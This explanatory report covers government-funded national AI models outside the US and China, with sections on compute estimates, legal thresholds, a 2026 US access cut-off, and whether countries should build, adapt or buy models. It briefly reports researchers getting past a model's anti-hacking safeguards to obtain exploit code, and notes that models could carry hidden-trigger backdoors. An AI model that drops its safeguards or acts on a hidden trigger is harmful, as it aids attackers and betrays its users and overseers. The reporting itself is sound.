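# Government-funded AI models in Latin America and other countries outside the United States and China

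## What national AI models are and how closeness to the frontier is measured

A national AI model is a foundation model that a country or group of countries, other than the United States and China, has built or adapted with material public support. A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data and usable for many tasks, such as answering questions, translating documents or writing software. National models include Chile's Latam-GPT, Switzerland's Apertus and the models that South Korean companies are building in a government-run competition.

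Many governments began funding national AI models after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Companies in the United States and China have developed virtually all of the top-ranked models, and the two countries hold about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Both claims come from *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the public page of an index launched in April 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Officials elsewhere worry about data security, jobs and growth, languages that foreign models handle badly, and losing access to those models altogether. Some want their country to build its own model, others would adapt or buy existing ones, and others would build jointly with neighbours.

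### How developers make a foundation model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them. To train one, the developer splits a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts each next token, and the training software compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This first stage, called pretraining, runs through trillions of tokens and produces a model that can continue almost any text. A second, usually shorter stage turns it into a usable assistant. The developer trains it on examples of good answers (fine-tuning) and often adds reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score.

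A model trained from scratch gets all its weights, or parameters, from the project's own training run. An adapted model starts from a base model that somebody else has already trained and changes its weights through further training. Adaptation is possible because some developers release open weights, which anyone may download and run under the developer's licence.

Projects that adapt an existing model change it to different degrees, and the methodology memo for CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) labels them accordingly. "Continued pretraining" means that the project trained the base model on more raw text, such as a large collection in the national language. "Fine-tuned" means that the project describes only training on examples, and "deployed" means that it discloses no change to the model. An adapted model may well outperform one trained from scratch, because it benefits from everything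 the base model's developer spent on it. It also inherits that developer's choice of data and usually the licence.

### What counts as public support

Governments fund models in the name of sovereign AI, the policy aim of bringing AI infrastructure, models or data under national control. The term has no agreed definition. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites two. The World Economic Forum's centres on reducing reliance on foreign technology by developing domestic capabilities, and IBM's centres on a nation's or organisation's ability to control its own AI systems. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* defines AI sovereignty as a state's capacity to make independent decisions about AI in its jurisdiction. A country that runs a downloaded American model on its own machines falls short of the World Economic Forum's definition but arguably meets the other two.

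Governments support models in four main ways. The most direct is for a public research institute to train the model with its own staff, as two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre did with Apertus.

In the second form, the state subsidises a consortium. SK Telecom, a South Korean telecoms company, leads the group behind the model A.X K1. The group also includes a games developer, a chip designer and two universities. The science ministry funds the programme through two agencies, but according to the CNAS index, SK Telecom bought the processors itself and the amount of public money is undisclosed.

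A state can also hold shares in the developer. Saudi Arabia launched a state-backed company, Humain, to build Arabic models (Singh and Sengupta, *Sovereign AI*, 2025). States with less capital to invest back AI differently. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) contrasts the United Arab Emirates, a small monarchy with sovereign wealth "to deploy at scale", with India, a lower-middle-income democracy that works through a government programme, the IndiaAI Mission.

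The fourth form is free time on a public supercomputer, which may need little new money. The Polish government and the European Union sponsored Helios, a Krakow supercomputer with 440 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, and the team building Poland's national language model moved its training there. Budget figures barely reflect this kind of support. In a November 2024 survey of early state-backed models, Lawfare, a US site on law and security, could find only about $560,000 of Swedish government money behind a family of Nordic-language models that used a Swedish supercomputer. Some projects combine several forms of support. Taiwan's TAIDE models, according to the same survey, had $7.4 million in funding, the national computing centre's processors and a base model from the American company Meta.

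The French company Mistral is a borderline case. It is private and sells its models commercially, but CSET counts it among France's investments in domestic capability, and Singh and Sengupta say it positions itself as a "public funded" European alternative. The CNAS memo excludes companies that advertise sovereignty without government backing. Pablo Chavez's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (2026) accordingly treats Mistral mainly as a supplier. Six national projects, including Danish, Bulgarian and Polish ones, build wholly or partly on its models. Under the definition at the start of this section, a model that Mistral makes with its own money for its own customers is not a national model. Mistral also has a partnership with Morocco on Arabic, Darija and Amazigh, and a model it made for Morocco would count as national if the Moroccan state paid a material share of the cost.

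### The size of the field

The CNAS index is the fullest count of government projects outside the United States and China. A project has to pass three tests to enter it:

- **Material government support.** There must be a documented instrument, such as a law, contract or grant agreement, and also a real contribution: money, a state investment, tax credits or land, or an allocation of computing time. A minister's endorsement is not enough.
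- **Sovereign intent.** The project must explicitly treat domestic AI capacity as a strategic asset that serves security, the economy, or language and culture.
- **Substantive deployment.** Where the budget is public, the government's share must reach $2 million for infrastructure or $250,000 for models and data. Where it is not, the researchers judge from the scale of the hardware, model or dataset.

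The index grew from one project in January 2023 to 185 in data through June 2026. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), published two days after the index page was updated, gives the total as 184. The projects span 67 countries, two-fifths of which back only one project.

Of the 185 projects, 59 percent are data centres, supercomputers and other infrastructure, 32 percent are models and 9 percent are data collections. Governments trained 21 models from scratch, more than double the number at the end of 2024. CNAS's figures are inconsistent about what share of the model projects this is. The 32 percent figure implies about 59 model projects, and a note on the index page gives roughly 63, so the share would be about 36 or 33 percent, but the August article puts it at about 40 percent. Recent growth is also uncertain. Chavez, a co-author of the index, had already counted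 17 from-scratch projects in data to January 2026, plus four that combined both methods. If the total of 21 includes those four, the number did not change in the first half of the year.

By design, the index excludes most research grants, laws or strategies with no technology spending attached, and projects that predate December 2022 unless they have received new AI investment since. It also excludes contracts that mainly buy off-the-shelf access to a commercial model, so a government following the "buy" strategy can be nearly absent from it. According to the CNAS memo, announced projects may never materialise, and the researchers may miss initiatives not documented in English or in easily translated sources. The index has no field for test results, so it can show how many models governments have backed but not how good they are.

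The distribution of models is more lopsided than that of projects. Stanford HAI counted publicly reported releases, including private ones, using data from the research group Epoch AI. It found 1,618 models from the United States by 2025, 849 from China and two from Latin America and the Caribbean. Stanford HAI calls the low regional figures conservative because documentation is less complete in those regions. The data included none of sub-Saharan Africa's small language-specific models.

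### Training compute and the legal lines

CNAS judges that all the from-scratch national models "lag far behind the frontier", and supports this with their size: about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, against 2.8 trillion in Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Size is a weak yardstick. It leaves out how much text the developer used, and in many large models most of the parameters sit idle at any given moment. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that went into training, takes account of both. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, and a rule of thumb gives a quick estimate:

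training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

In its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) gives this formula for "dense" models, which use every parameter on every token. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. The model performs about two (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction, and the software needs about four more to work out the correction. For a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens, the estimate is 6 × 10 billion × 2 trillion, or 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

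Many recent large models use a design called mixture of experts, which divides the parameters into blocks and sends each token through only a few of them. For these models, the formula should count only the active parameters, which are the ones used for each token. If the ministry's model had 100 billion parameters but only 10 billion active ones, the estimate would not change.

The compute estimate for A.X K1 depends heavily on whether it uses active or total parameters. The model has 519 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active, and SK Telecom's group trained it on about 10 trillion tokens. The active count gives roughly 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The total count would give about 3 × 10^25, sixteen times as much.

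A second way to estimate compute, which can serve as a check on the first, is to multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that peak they achieved. The Korean group used between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips for about 73 days, so to reach 2 × 10^24 FLOP each chip had to sustain some 200 to 310 trillion operations a second. That is believable, since the Commission puts the peak of the closely related H100 at 989 trillion. Neither method is exact. The Commission accepts an error of 30 percent, and the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* from the Joint Research Centre, the EU's in-house science service, lists complex architectures among the difficulties.

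The EU and California have both set legal thresholds for training compute. Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and they class it as posing systemic risk. California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A.X K1's training compute, as estimated above, is about a fifth of the EU threshold and a fiftieth of California's. Using the model's total parameters in the formula would wrongly put it above the EU threshold.

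Both laws count compute from more than the last training run. SB 53 adds any later fine-tuning to the original training. For the European threshold, the European Commission includes the compute used to train any existing weights a model starts from, so an adapted model can have a large total even if the national project itself used little compute.

The thresholds have stayed the same while the technology has advanced. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the European threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. The Commission can change it, but the consolidated text of July 2026 still set it at 10^25 operations. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the state's definition. A model above either threshold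 is therefore not necessarily among the best of its time. Compute is also a poor guide to quality because developers keep finding ways to get better results from the same number of operations.

### Scores and months

"Near-frontier" has no agreed meaning. Some writers prefer "frontier-adjacent", and Chavez calls Mistral "frontier-class" without giving a threshold. The term is informative only if the writer states how far a model is from the frontier, and there are two common ways to do that.

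The first measure is a model's score as a share of the best model's score on the same test at the same date. The usual test is the Intelligence Index, a combined benchmark score that the testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes. If the best model scores 60 and a national model scores 42, the national model stands at 70 percent. It may still do less than 70 percent of the work a buyer needs, because the points it misses may be for the hard tasks that the buyer cares about. The firm revises the index from time to time, and scores from different versions are not comparable. A general index also does not measure command of Quechua or knowledge of Korean law, which some of these projects are meant to provide.

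The second is capability lag, the number of months between a frontier model reaching a level of performance and a national model matching it. If a frontier model first scored 42 in March 2025 and the national model reached 42 in July 2026, the lag is 16 months. A lag in months is easier to understand than a percentage and depends less on how the test's points are spaced. But calculating it requires results for old and new models on the same version of the index, and those do not always exist.

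The gap in score can widen while the lag in time stays the same. A country whose model is always 12 months behind the frontier trails by 10 points when the frontier climbs 10 points a year, and by 20 when it climbs 20 points a year. The score gap matters more to a ministry choosing a model to use today. The time lag is more useful to a ministry deciding whether to fund another round of training, because it indicates how old the abilities it is paying for will be when the model is ready.

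## The case for building national models

The argument for building a national model does not depend on matching the best American ones. *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay that makes one of the fullest versions of this argument, says that a country such as Germany or Japan should keep seeking access to American frontier models and train its own as a fallback in case it loses that access. It says the fallback matters most where a small gap in capability does damage, as in defence against a better-equipped attacker or in markets where the leader takes most of the sales. The essay's author entered the British government through its Foundation Model Taskforce, which decided that a "BritGPT" would waste public money. The author still has sympathy for that decision but tries to make the strongest case for the other side.

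### Washington has already cut off access once

On June 9, 2026, the American company Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against its use for hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. The US government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the method got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an attack.

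On June 12, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that immediately required it to have a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, though its older models stayed available. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that other public models could find the same minor flaws.

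The order had little basis in earlier practice. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department had held that using cloud software remotely does not count as an export. A bill to give the department power over remote access was still before Congress, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not have to (S&P Global, 2026).

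A second letter, on June 26, let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Fable 5 remained restricted, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small preview at the government's request. Axios reported that the preview included around 20 companies, all with government approval, and an AFP report carried by Ammon News described it as US-only.

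The department lifted its controls on both Anthropic models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, almost three weeks after the shutdown. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls. The White House cleared GPT-5.6 for general release about a week later.

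The US curbs on access to Anthropic's AI made no exception for allies. Downing Street asked for a British exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). NATO also lost access, and the European Union had to take its case to the White House because Anthropic could not help. DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) reports that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said at that month's G7 summit that his side would not buy models if overnight "you can just flip the switch", and that India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for "broad and inclusive" access.

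Only some of the critics wanted their countries to train models. Tom's Hardware reported that the British Labour MP Al Carns did. Macron promoted a joint French and Indian effort while also exploring ways for Europeans to use the American models through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). Clemens Fuest, president of Germany's ifo Institute, called for data centres, chip factories and power supply. By his figures, Europe controls less than 5 percent of the world's AI infrastructure, compared with 75 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China.

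### Chokepoints and the precedent of satellite navigation

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described this kind of power in 2019, using financial messaging and the internet as their examples. Global networks tend to run through a few hubs. A state with a hub on its territory can cut others off (the "chokepoint effect") or watch the traffic passing through (the "panopticon effect"). Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, apply the idea to frontier AI, where the hubs are a handful of companies and the cloud services that deliver their models. They expect, as the theory predicts, that each use of a chokepoint will give the countries cut off a reason to find a way around it.

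Their closest precedent is satellite navigation. For years the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal. It stopped in 2000 but could still deny the service in a crisis, and that possibility was enough to make others build their own systems. Europe built Galileo, Russia restored GLONASS and China built BeiDou, together spending tens of billions of dollars. European governments did so even though they were allied with Washington, because no promise of access could be fully credible. Woodward and Rogoyski think a credible promise is even harder to make in AI, where private companies own the models and answer to shareholders and creditors as well as to their government.

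The satellite navigation precedent helps explain why allies build duplicates, but it is a weaker guide to what they will get. A second satellite system does much the same job as the first, and a position fix good enough for a ship today will be good enough in ten years. A national model built on a smaller budget starts behind the frontier and falls further behind unless the government keeps paying for new ones, and frontier training costs rise every year.

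The June episode is also better evidence for hosting a model domestically than for training one. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves conclude that frontier training is out of reach for countries starting with little capability, and recommend that these countries run open-weight or licensed models on domestic machines. During the shutdown, Anthropic's customers could still use Claude Opus 4.8, which was probably better than any national alternative. American companies also have good reason to oppose another cut-off, because they earn a growing share of their revenue abroad.

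Supporters of building national models can answer that the next order might also cover older models, and that commercial interest did not prevent the first one. Buying from several American suppliers is not enough either, because on June 26 the newest models of both Anthropic and OpenAI were under government restriction at the same time. The Tokyo company Sakana AI nonetheless advertises its system, which switches between publicly available models, as free of export-control risk, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*.

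### Chinese open weights are an uncertain substitute

The strongest open-weight models come from China. CEPA, a Washington think tank, says one of their attractions is that no country can suddenly ban their use. A downloaded copy keeps working whatever its developer later decides. Such software is hard to contain, as the United States learned in the 1990s when it restricted exports of strong encryption. People copied and shared the code at almost no cost, and by 2000 Washington had dropped most of the restrictions.

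A government can still stop developers from releasing their next model. In July 2026 Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, including open ones. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) links the talks to concern about what the models could do in cyberattacks. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* cautioned that officials had decided nothing and published no regulation. By mid-August, Cheung and Wang's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (2026) saw policy converging on three tiers. Developers would release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review and keep the most sensitive ones inside China.

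Chinese companies also have commercial reasons to close their models. In April, ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* reported that Alibaba and Z.ai were offering new models only as hosted services because they needed the income. However, Yicai Global's *China’s AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals* reported that on August 13 Alibaba published the weights of a flagship "Max" model for the first time and DeepSeek released its V4 Pro openly. A ministry planning several years ahead cannot count on either policy lasting.

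Even a steady supply of foreign open-weight models would not suit every use. *Against Comparative Advantage* argues that relying on China is riskiest for a government in the fields where capability matters most, such as national security. A developer could train a model to misbehave in response to a hidden trigger, and researchers have no reliable way to find such a backdoor. American open-weight models carry less political risk, but their developers have little reason to give away models that compete with their own paid products.

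The US government could also restrict access to Chinese models. In July, after reports that it was considering limits on Chinese open weights, an association asked it to preserve access on behalf of 179 founders and companies. Two days later, a coalition including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta published a defence of open models. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own copies of lawfully obtained weights, along with machines to run them, rather than assume they can download a model when they need it.

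This advice sets a high bar for national models, since a new one has to be more useful than the models already in storage. In July, that bar was Moonshot's Kimi K3. British and American government testers had it attack a simulated company network, where a complete break-in took 32 steps. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, which the testers ran with safeguards off. In a separate test of 41 recent browser-engine flaws, the best closed models achieved the most severe kind of exploit on about 20, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

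*Against Comparative Advantage* calls for national laboratories to "extend the open-source frontier", which means overtaking the best existing open models. But it attributes the weakness of American open-model groups to a lack of user data and of expensive practice environments for reinforcement learning, and a new national laboratory would lack both as well. A better argument for building national models is that a downloaded model stays as it is unless someone improves it, and that takes people who have trained large models.

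### What steel does and does not teach about AI

Under the theory of comparative advantage, a country should specialise in what it makes at the lowest cost relative to other goods, and trade for the rest. In 1969 the World Bank used this reasoning to advise South Korea to make machinery instead of building its planned integrated steel mill. Korea had no iron ore, little capital and a small home market, and Japan's Nippon Steel, the world's most efficient producer, dominated the largest market nearby. Based on that advice, the US Export-Import Bank refused a loan to the new steel company, POSCO.

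Korea built the mill anyway. By 1981 the World Bank was calling POSCO "the world's most efficient producer of steel". Four years later its production costs were below Nippon Steel's, and in 1986 it formed a joint venture with US Steel to modernise a plant in California. *Against Comparative Advantage* argues that the Bank's error was to treat Korea's weaknesses as fixed. A country trains steelworkers and engineers by making steel, which changes what it is good at. Economists call this dynamic comparative advantage. By the same reasoning, a mediocre first national AI model may still be worth the money, because the team that trained it will make a better second one.

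The comparison with POSCO partly holds. Woodward and Rogoyski list the frontier laboratories' know-how among the things that "money alone does not buy", and a team can learn some of it only by running large training jobs and fixing what goes wrong. But POSCO needed 12 years, which it had because steelmaking changed slowly. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rival can match a two-year-old model with about an eighth of the compute. This helps latecomers, but their own models lose value just as fast.

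The markets for steel and AI models also differ. A mill slightly less efficient than the best can still sell its steel at the world price because the buyer gets much the same product, but a model slightly worse than the best competes with open weights that are free to download. A steel mill also stays productive for decades, while AI chips lose value quickly as faster ones appear. Only the skills from a country's first training run last, and skilled people can leave for better-paid jobs abroad. POSCO is also a single success. The essay does not count the state-backed mills elsewhere that never became competitive, so it cannot show how often such investments succeed.

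China's AI companies are a better test of learning by doing than POSCO. In 2023 and 2024 they released models clearly worse than the leading American ones, and by 2026 they had closed much of the gap. It is unclear how much of that progress came from the experience of building models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of training on millions of exchanges with Claude, a shortcut known as distillation. According to Cheung and Wang, leading Chinese founders still put the country roughly two years behind the United States because it lacks computing power. If China cannot close the rest of the gap with 15 percent of the world's AI infrastructure, a country with a small fraction of that should not expect experience to close it. Building a model might still give such a country a team that can adapt, test and repair other people's models, but it could probably train that team for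 less than a large model costs.

### Languages, laws and local knowledge

A model learns from the text its developer collects, and a company has little reason to collect text in a language with few paying customers. Developers usually derive tokens, the pieces into which a model splits text, from the training collection. If most of that collection is English, words in other languages break into more tokens, and the same question takes more computation to process. A model may also get local law and custom wrong. For example, one trained mainly on American legal writing may apply American law to a question about Chilean tenancy. Projects such as Latam-GPT in Chile and the Indian company Sarvam's models, which serve health and education in Indian languages, address needs like these.

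This argument is the easiest to accept, but acting on it seldom requires training a model from scratch. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that fine-tuning an open-weight model for a national language costs single-digit millions of dollars. Saudi Arabia's Humain built Arabic models on Meta's Llama 2. For legal questions, a ministry can give any model the relevant statute along with each question. Companies may also fill the gap themselves. Domyn, based in Milan, says its Europa model will support all 24 official EU languages.

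Training from scratch gives a government control over things that are hard to change afterwards, including how the model splits words and the data it is first trained on. This control matters to a state that must account for every source in the training data, or that objects to how a Chinese or American base model describes the country's history. A health service that needs leaflets in Quechua would care much more about whether the translations are accurate.

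### A model as bargaining power

Access to American models has already become a diplomatic favour. *Against Comparative Advantage* cites a report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, on a visit to Japan, told its government which Japanese banks would get Anthropic's Mythos. Countries could threaten to retaliate by restricting key exports, such as the Dutch company ASML's chipmaking machines, but only if they could withstand Washington's response. A domestic model would make a stand-off easier to endure. The author also expects it to improve the terms a country can negotiate and lower the prices American companies can charge, even if few people use it.

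A national model can give a country more bargaining power over the terms of frontier access by improving its fallback. Suppose frontier access is worth 100 to a country and its best fallback is worth 60. Losing access would leave it 40 worse off, so it should accept any conditions that reduce the value of access by less than 40. A national model worth 75 lowers that limit to 25. But if the country already has open weights worth 75, a national model worth 60 does not change the limit. A national model therefore adds bargaining power only if it is better than the free alternatives, or if the government can trust it for uses where it would not use a Chinese model.

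So far there is little sign of the effect. The United Arab Emirates had already developed its own Falcon models when it negotiated a large AI campus with the United States, but it still accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. It needed chips, which a model cannot replace. France had Mistral, the strongest AI developer in Europe, but lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 on the same day as everyone else. Lutnick's conditions for lifting the controls all concerned Anthropic's conduct, not the alternatives available to foreign governments.

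## The case for adapting and buying instead

The opposing view is that most countries should give up on training leading models and spend the money on getting and using models built elsewhere. They would pay for access to American models, run open-weight models on domestic machines, and train those further where they handle local needs badly. Few supporters of this view deny that dependence is dangerous, but they think a country that tried and failed to build a leading model would be just as dependent, and poorer.

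### The rising cost of a frontier training run

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, the cost of frontier training runs is growing by a factor of 3.5 a year. Their compute has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, while a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year since 2023. Dividing 5 by 1.49 gives about 3.4, close to the estimated growth in cost. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Epoch AI's slower long-run figure, a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, and expect single runs to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

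Cost growth may have slowed recently. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, which draws on Epoch AI's estimates for individual models, shows the record cost rising roughly tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026, which is only about a doubling each year. But Epoch AI has estimated costs for just some models, and a new estimate could raise the record.

These figures include only the hardware and energy for the final run. A developer also pays for experiments, failed runs and the machines that serve its users. Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter of 2026 was almost $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

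Woodward and Rogoyski call a cluster of 100,000 chips the working unit of frontier compute in 2026. They estimate that it costs $3–5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. That price may be too low, since Epoch AI puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion, which works out at $5–7 billion for 130 to 180 megawatts. Epoch AI also estimates that owning and running such a centre costs $8.5 million per megawatt a year, or $1.1–1.5 billion a year for the cluster. A country with this cluster would still be far behind the leaders. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's capacity at the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, so 100,000 H100s would be about 6 percent of it.

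Hiring researchers is harder than buying chips. Woodward and Rogoyski think a country starting with little capability cannot hire a research workforce at national scale. In *The Moonshot* (2026), Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, estimates that a serious attempt by a group of countries would need $65 billion over four years for staff, including about 150 senior researchers at $5–8 million a year each. His figures are rough, since 150 people on that pay would cost $3–5 billion over four years and he budgets $10 billion for them. But there is good reason to expect high salaries, because American companies pay partly in shares that may soar in value, and a public project would have to match that in cash.

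### What a fixed budget buys

Suppose a government spends $500 million a year on training, and in the first year this pays for a run as large as the leading AI developers'. The table shows what happens after three years if the budget stays the same.

| Growth in the cost of a frontier run | Cost after three years | Share that $500 million covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times a year (the record since GPT-4) | $4 billion | 12.5% |
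| 2.4 times a year (the trend since 2016) | $6.9 billion | 7% |
| 3.5 times a year (the trend since 2020) | $21 billion | 2% |

The percentages overstate the loss, because $500 million buys a better model each year. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the compute needed to match an existing model halves every eight months. If that is right, better methods cut the cost of matching it by a factor of 2.8 a year. Cheaper chips cut it by another factor of 1.49, for a combined factor of 4.2.

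With frontier costs growing 3.5-fold a year, the best model in month 19 would cost about $3.7 billion when new. A latecomer could match it for $500 million by the end of the third year, so the government would then be about 17 months behind. The gap would grow by five or six months each year after that. A more cautious figure comes from Woodward and Rogoyski, who say a 2023 model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train could be matched for single-digit millions by 2026. If that means a tenfold saving over three years, the government would be about 22 months behind.

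Both results overstate how well the national programme would do, since they assume that it starts level with the leaders and has staff who know the latest methods. They still show that a steady budget can produce steadily better models, but it cannot keep a country at the frontier.

### How the pursuit of sovereignty can backfire

Leicht thinks trying to build leading models could do harm beyond wasting money. Leicht's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* assumes that AI progress will continue and that the best systems will bring large economic and military advantages. A country without them would still face hackers and foreign competitors who have them. In the "permanent periphery" of the title, a country might keep getting richer in absolute terms, but its exports would buy a shrinking share of what the leading economies produce, and it would lose its influence over those economies.

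In Leicht's account, a government first protects its national model by telling public offices to buy it, then putting regulatory obstacles in front of foreign rivals. Local companies end up with worse AI than their competitors abroad and lose sales, much as high energy prices have hurt industry in many countries. The government then has to protect those companies too. Taiwan and South Korea sheltered their industries and later returned to world markets, but they were growing faster than the rest of the world at the time. Leicht does not expect the same from countries with ageing populations.

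A national model can also delay better decisions. Leicht's *Import Imperatives*, written in early 2026, argues that the government in the most dangerous position is one that understands how much AI matters and has put a few hundred million into a domestic developer. Whenever something alarming happens abroad, ministers can tell themselves that the developer is working on it, and they wait another year because admitting failure is embarrassing.

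Leicht thinks these countries should trade for access to American models. American developers are short of places to put data centres, and a country can offer sites, electricity or money in return for the same models on the same terms that American customers get. Leicht thinks each country should also specialise in things an AI-driven economy will need, such as chipmaking machines, medicines or factory production. Chatham House, a British think tank, also lists specialisation among the options for middle powers.

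Much of this depends on whether a government makes its offices use its model. If it doesn't, the spiral of protection never begins, and Leicht accepts limited support for domestic developers on those terms. There is also little evidence so far of this spiral in AI. Leicht's main example is a video-calling tool that French civil servants have to use, which is annoying but has not made French industry uncompetitive. The assumption that only the best AI will do also fits some work, such as defending a bank against an attacker's model, much better than work with no opponent, such as translating a tax form.

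### Using models instead of making them

The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (January 2026) emphasises how governments use AI more than who makes it. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's summary, a country needs some domestic computing power for critical functions, but most cannot match frontier developers and do not need to. They will fall behind mainly by failing to use existing models.

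Falling prices support this view. The price of running a model at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. A health service that has reorganised its records and trained its staff can keep switching to cheaper and better models, while one that spent the money on its own model has an asset that loses value quickly. But heavy use also makes losing access more damaging. When Anthropic withdrew its newest models in June 2026, businesses that had built them into their work had to stop mid-task.

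Woodward and Rogoyski propose several protections against that risk. Governments would negotiate with Washington for published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation and exemptions for allies. Important organisations would use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, keep an open-weight model at home as a fallback, and practise switching to it. Countries too small to afford enough machines could share them with neighbours. The rest of the money would go on training people and on ordinary computer security, which Woodward and Rogoyski think would almost certainly protect a poor country more than training a model.

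The domestic part of this is cheap by frontier standards. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that machines to run models for government and critical services would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, and independent testing and skills tens of millions a year. A government that spent $100 million on machines, $5 million on adapting a model and $30 million a year on testing and skills would spend $195 million in three years, before electricity and subscriptions, compared with $1.5 billion for the training budget in the earlier example. A government that stores a model's weights also needs enough hardware to run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3. These would cost roughly $2–3 million at the price per chip implied by Woodward and Rogoyski's cluster, and a government with many users would need many such sets.

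The negotiated guarantee is the weakest layer, because an American promise of access is no more credible for AI than it was for GPS. A guarantee would still be useful if it gave a few months' notice, but the fallback has to work without it.

*Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) reaches a similar position based on the experience of India and the United Arab Emirates. The Emirates have reportedly spent $148 billion on AI at home and abroad since the start of 2024. They first used both American and Chinese technology, but moved closer to American suppliers after the United States imposed export restrictions on them in 2023. Joshi concludes that this deepened their reliance on the United States. Countries with smaller budgets are therefore unlikely to be able to buy independence.

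Joshi recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country builds some capabilities of its own and spreads its remaining dependence across partners. The main example is a supercomputer that the Emirati group G42, a university in Abu Dhabi and the American company Cerebras agreed in February 2026 to set up in India. The Emirates will pay for it, and it will run under Indian rules that keep the data in the country. This gives India more control than renting a foreign service would, but the United States still has leverage because the chips are American. One agreement is also too little evidence to judge how such a partnership would hold up in a dispute. Joshi counts India's state-backed language models as a success, so the Carnegie essay is an argument against self-sufficiency more than national models.

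### If negotiated access fails

Leicht's plan relies on American companies defending their foreign customers. Leicht argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded during the June shutdown, that a company with data centres in an allied country would lobby Washington not to cut that country off. The interview also includes evidence against relying on such deals. A technology agreement between Britain and the United States ran into trouble after American negotiators brought food safety standards into the talks, and OpenAI pulled back from its part of the British plans, citing copyright and energy prices.

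Few countries can offer such a deal. Leicht thinks a developer would want about a gigawatt of capacity within two years. That is about 3 percent of British generating capacity, by the figures in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, and it would be a far larger share in a small country. Without a gigawatt or some other asset that Washington needs, a government buys on the same terms as any other customer. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes the American lead as a narrow and probably shrinking window for shaping how AI spreads. That may help buyers somewhat, because it gives Washington a reason to offer acceptable terms soon.

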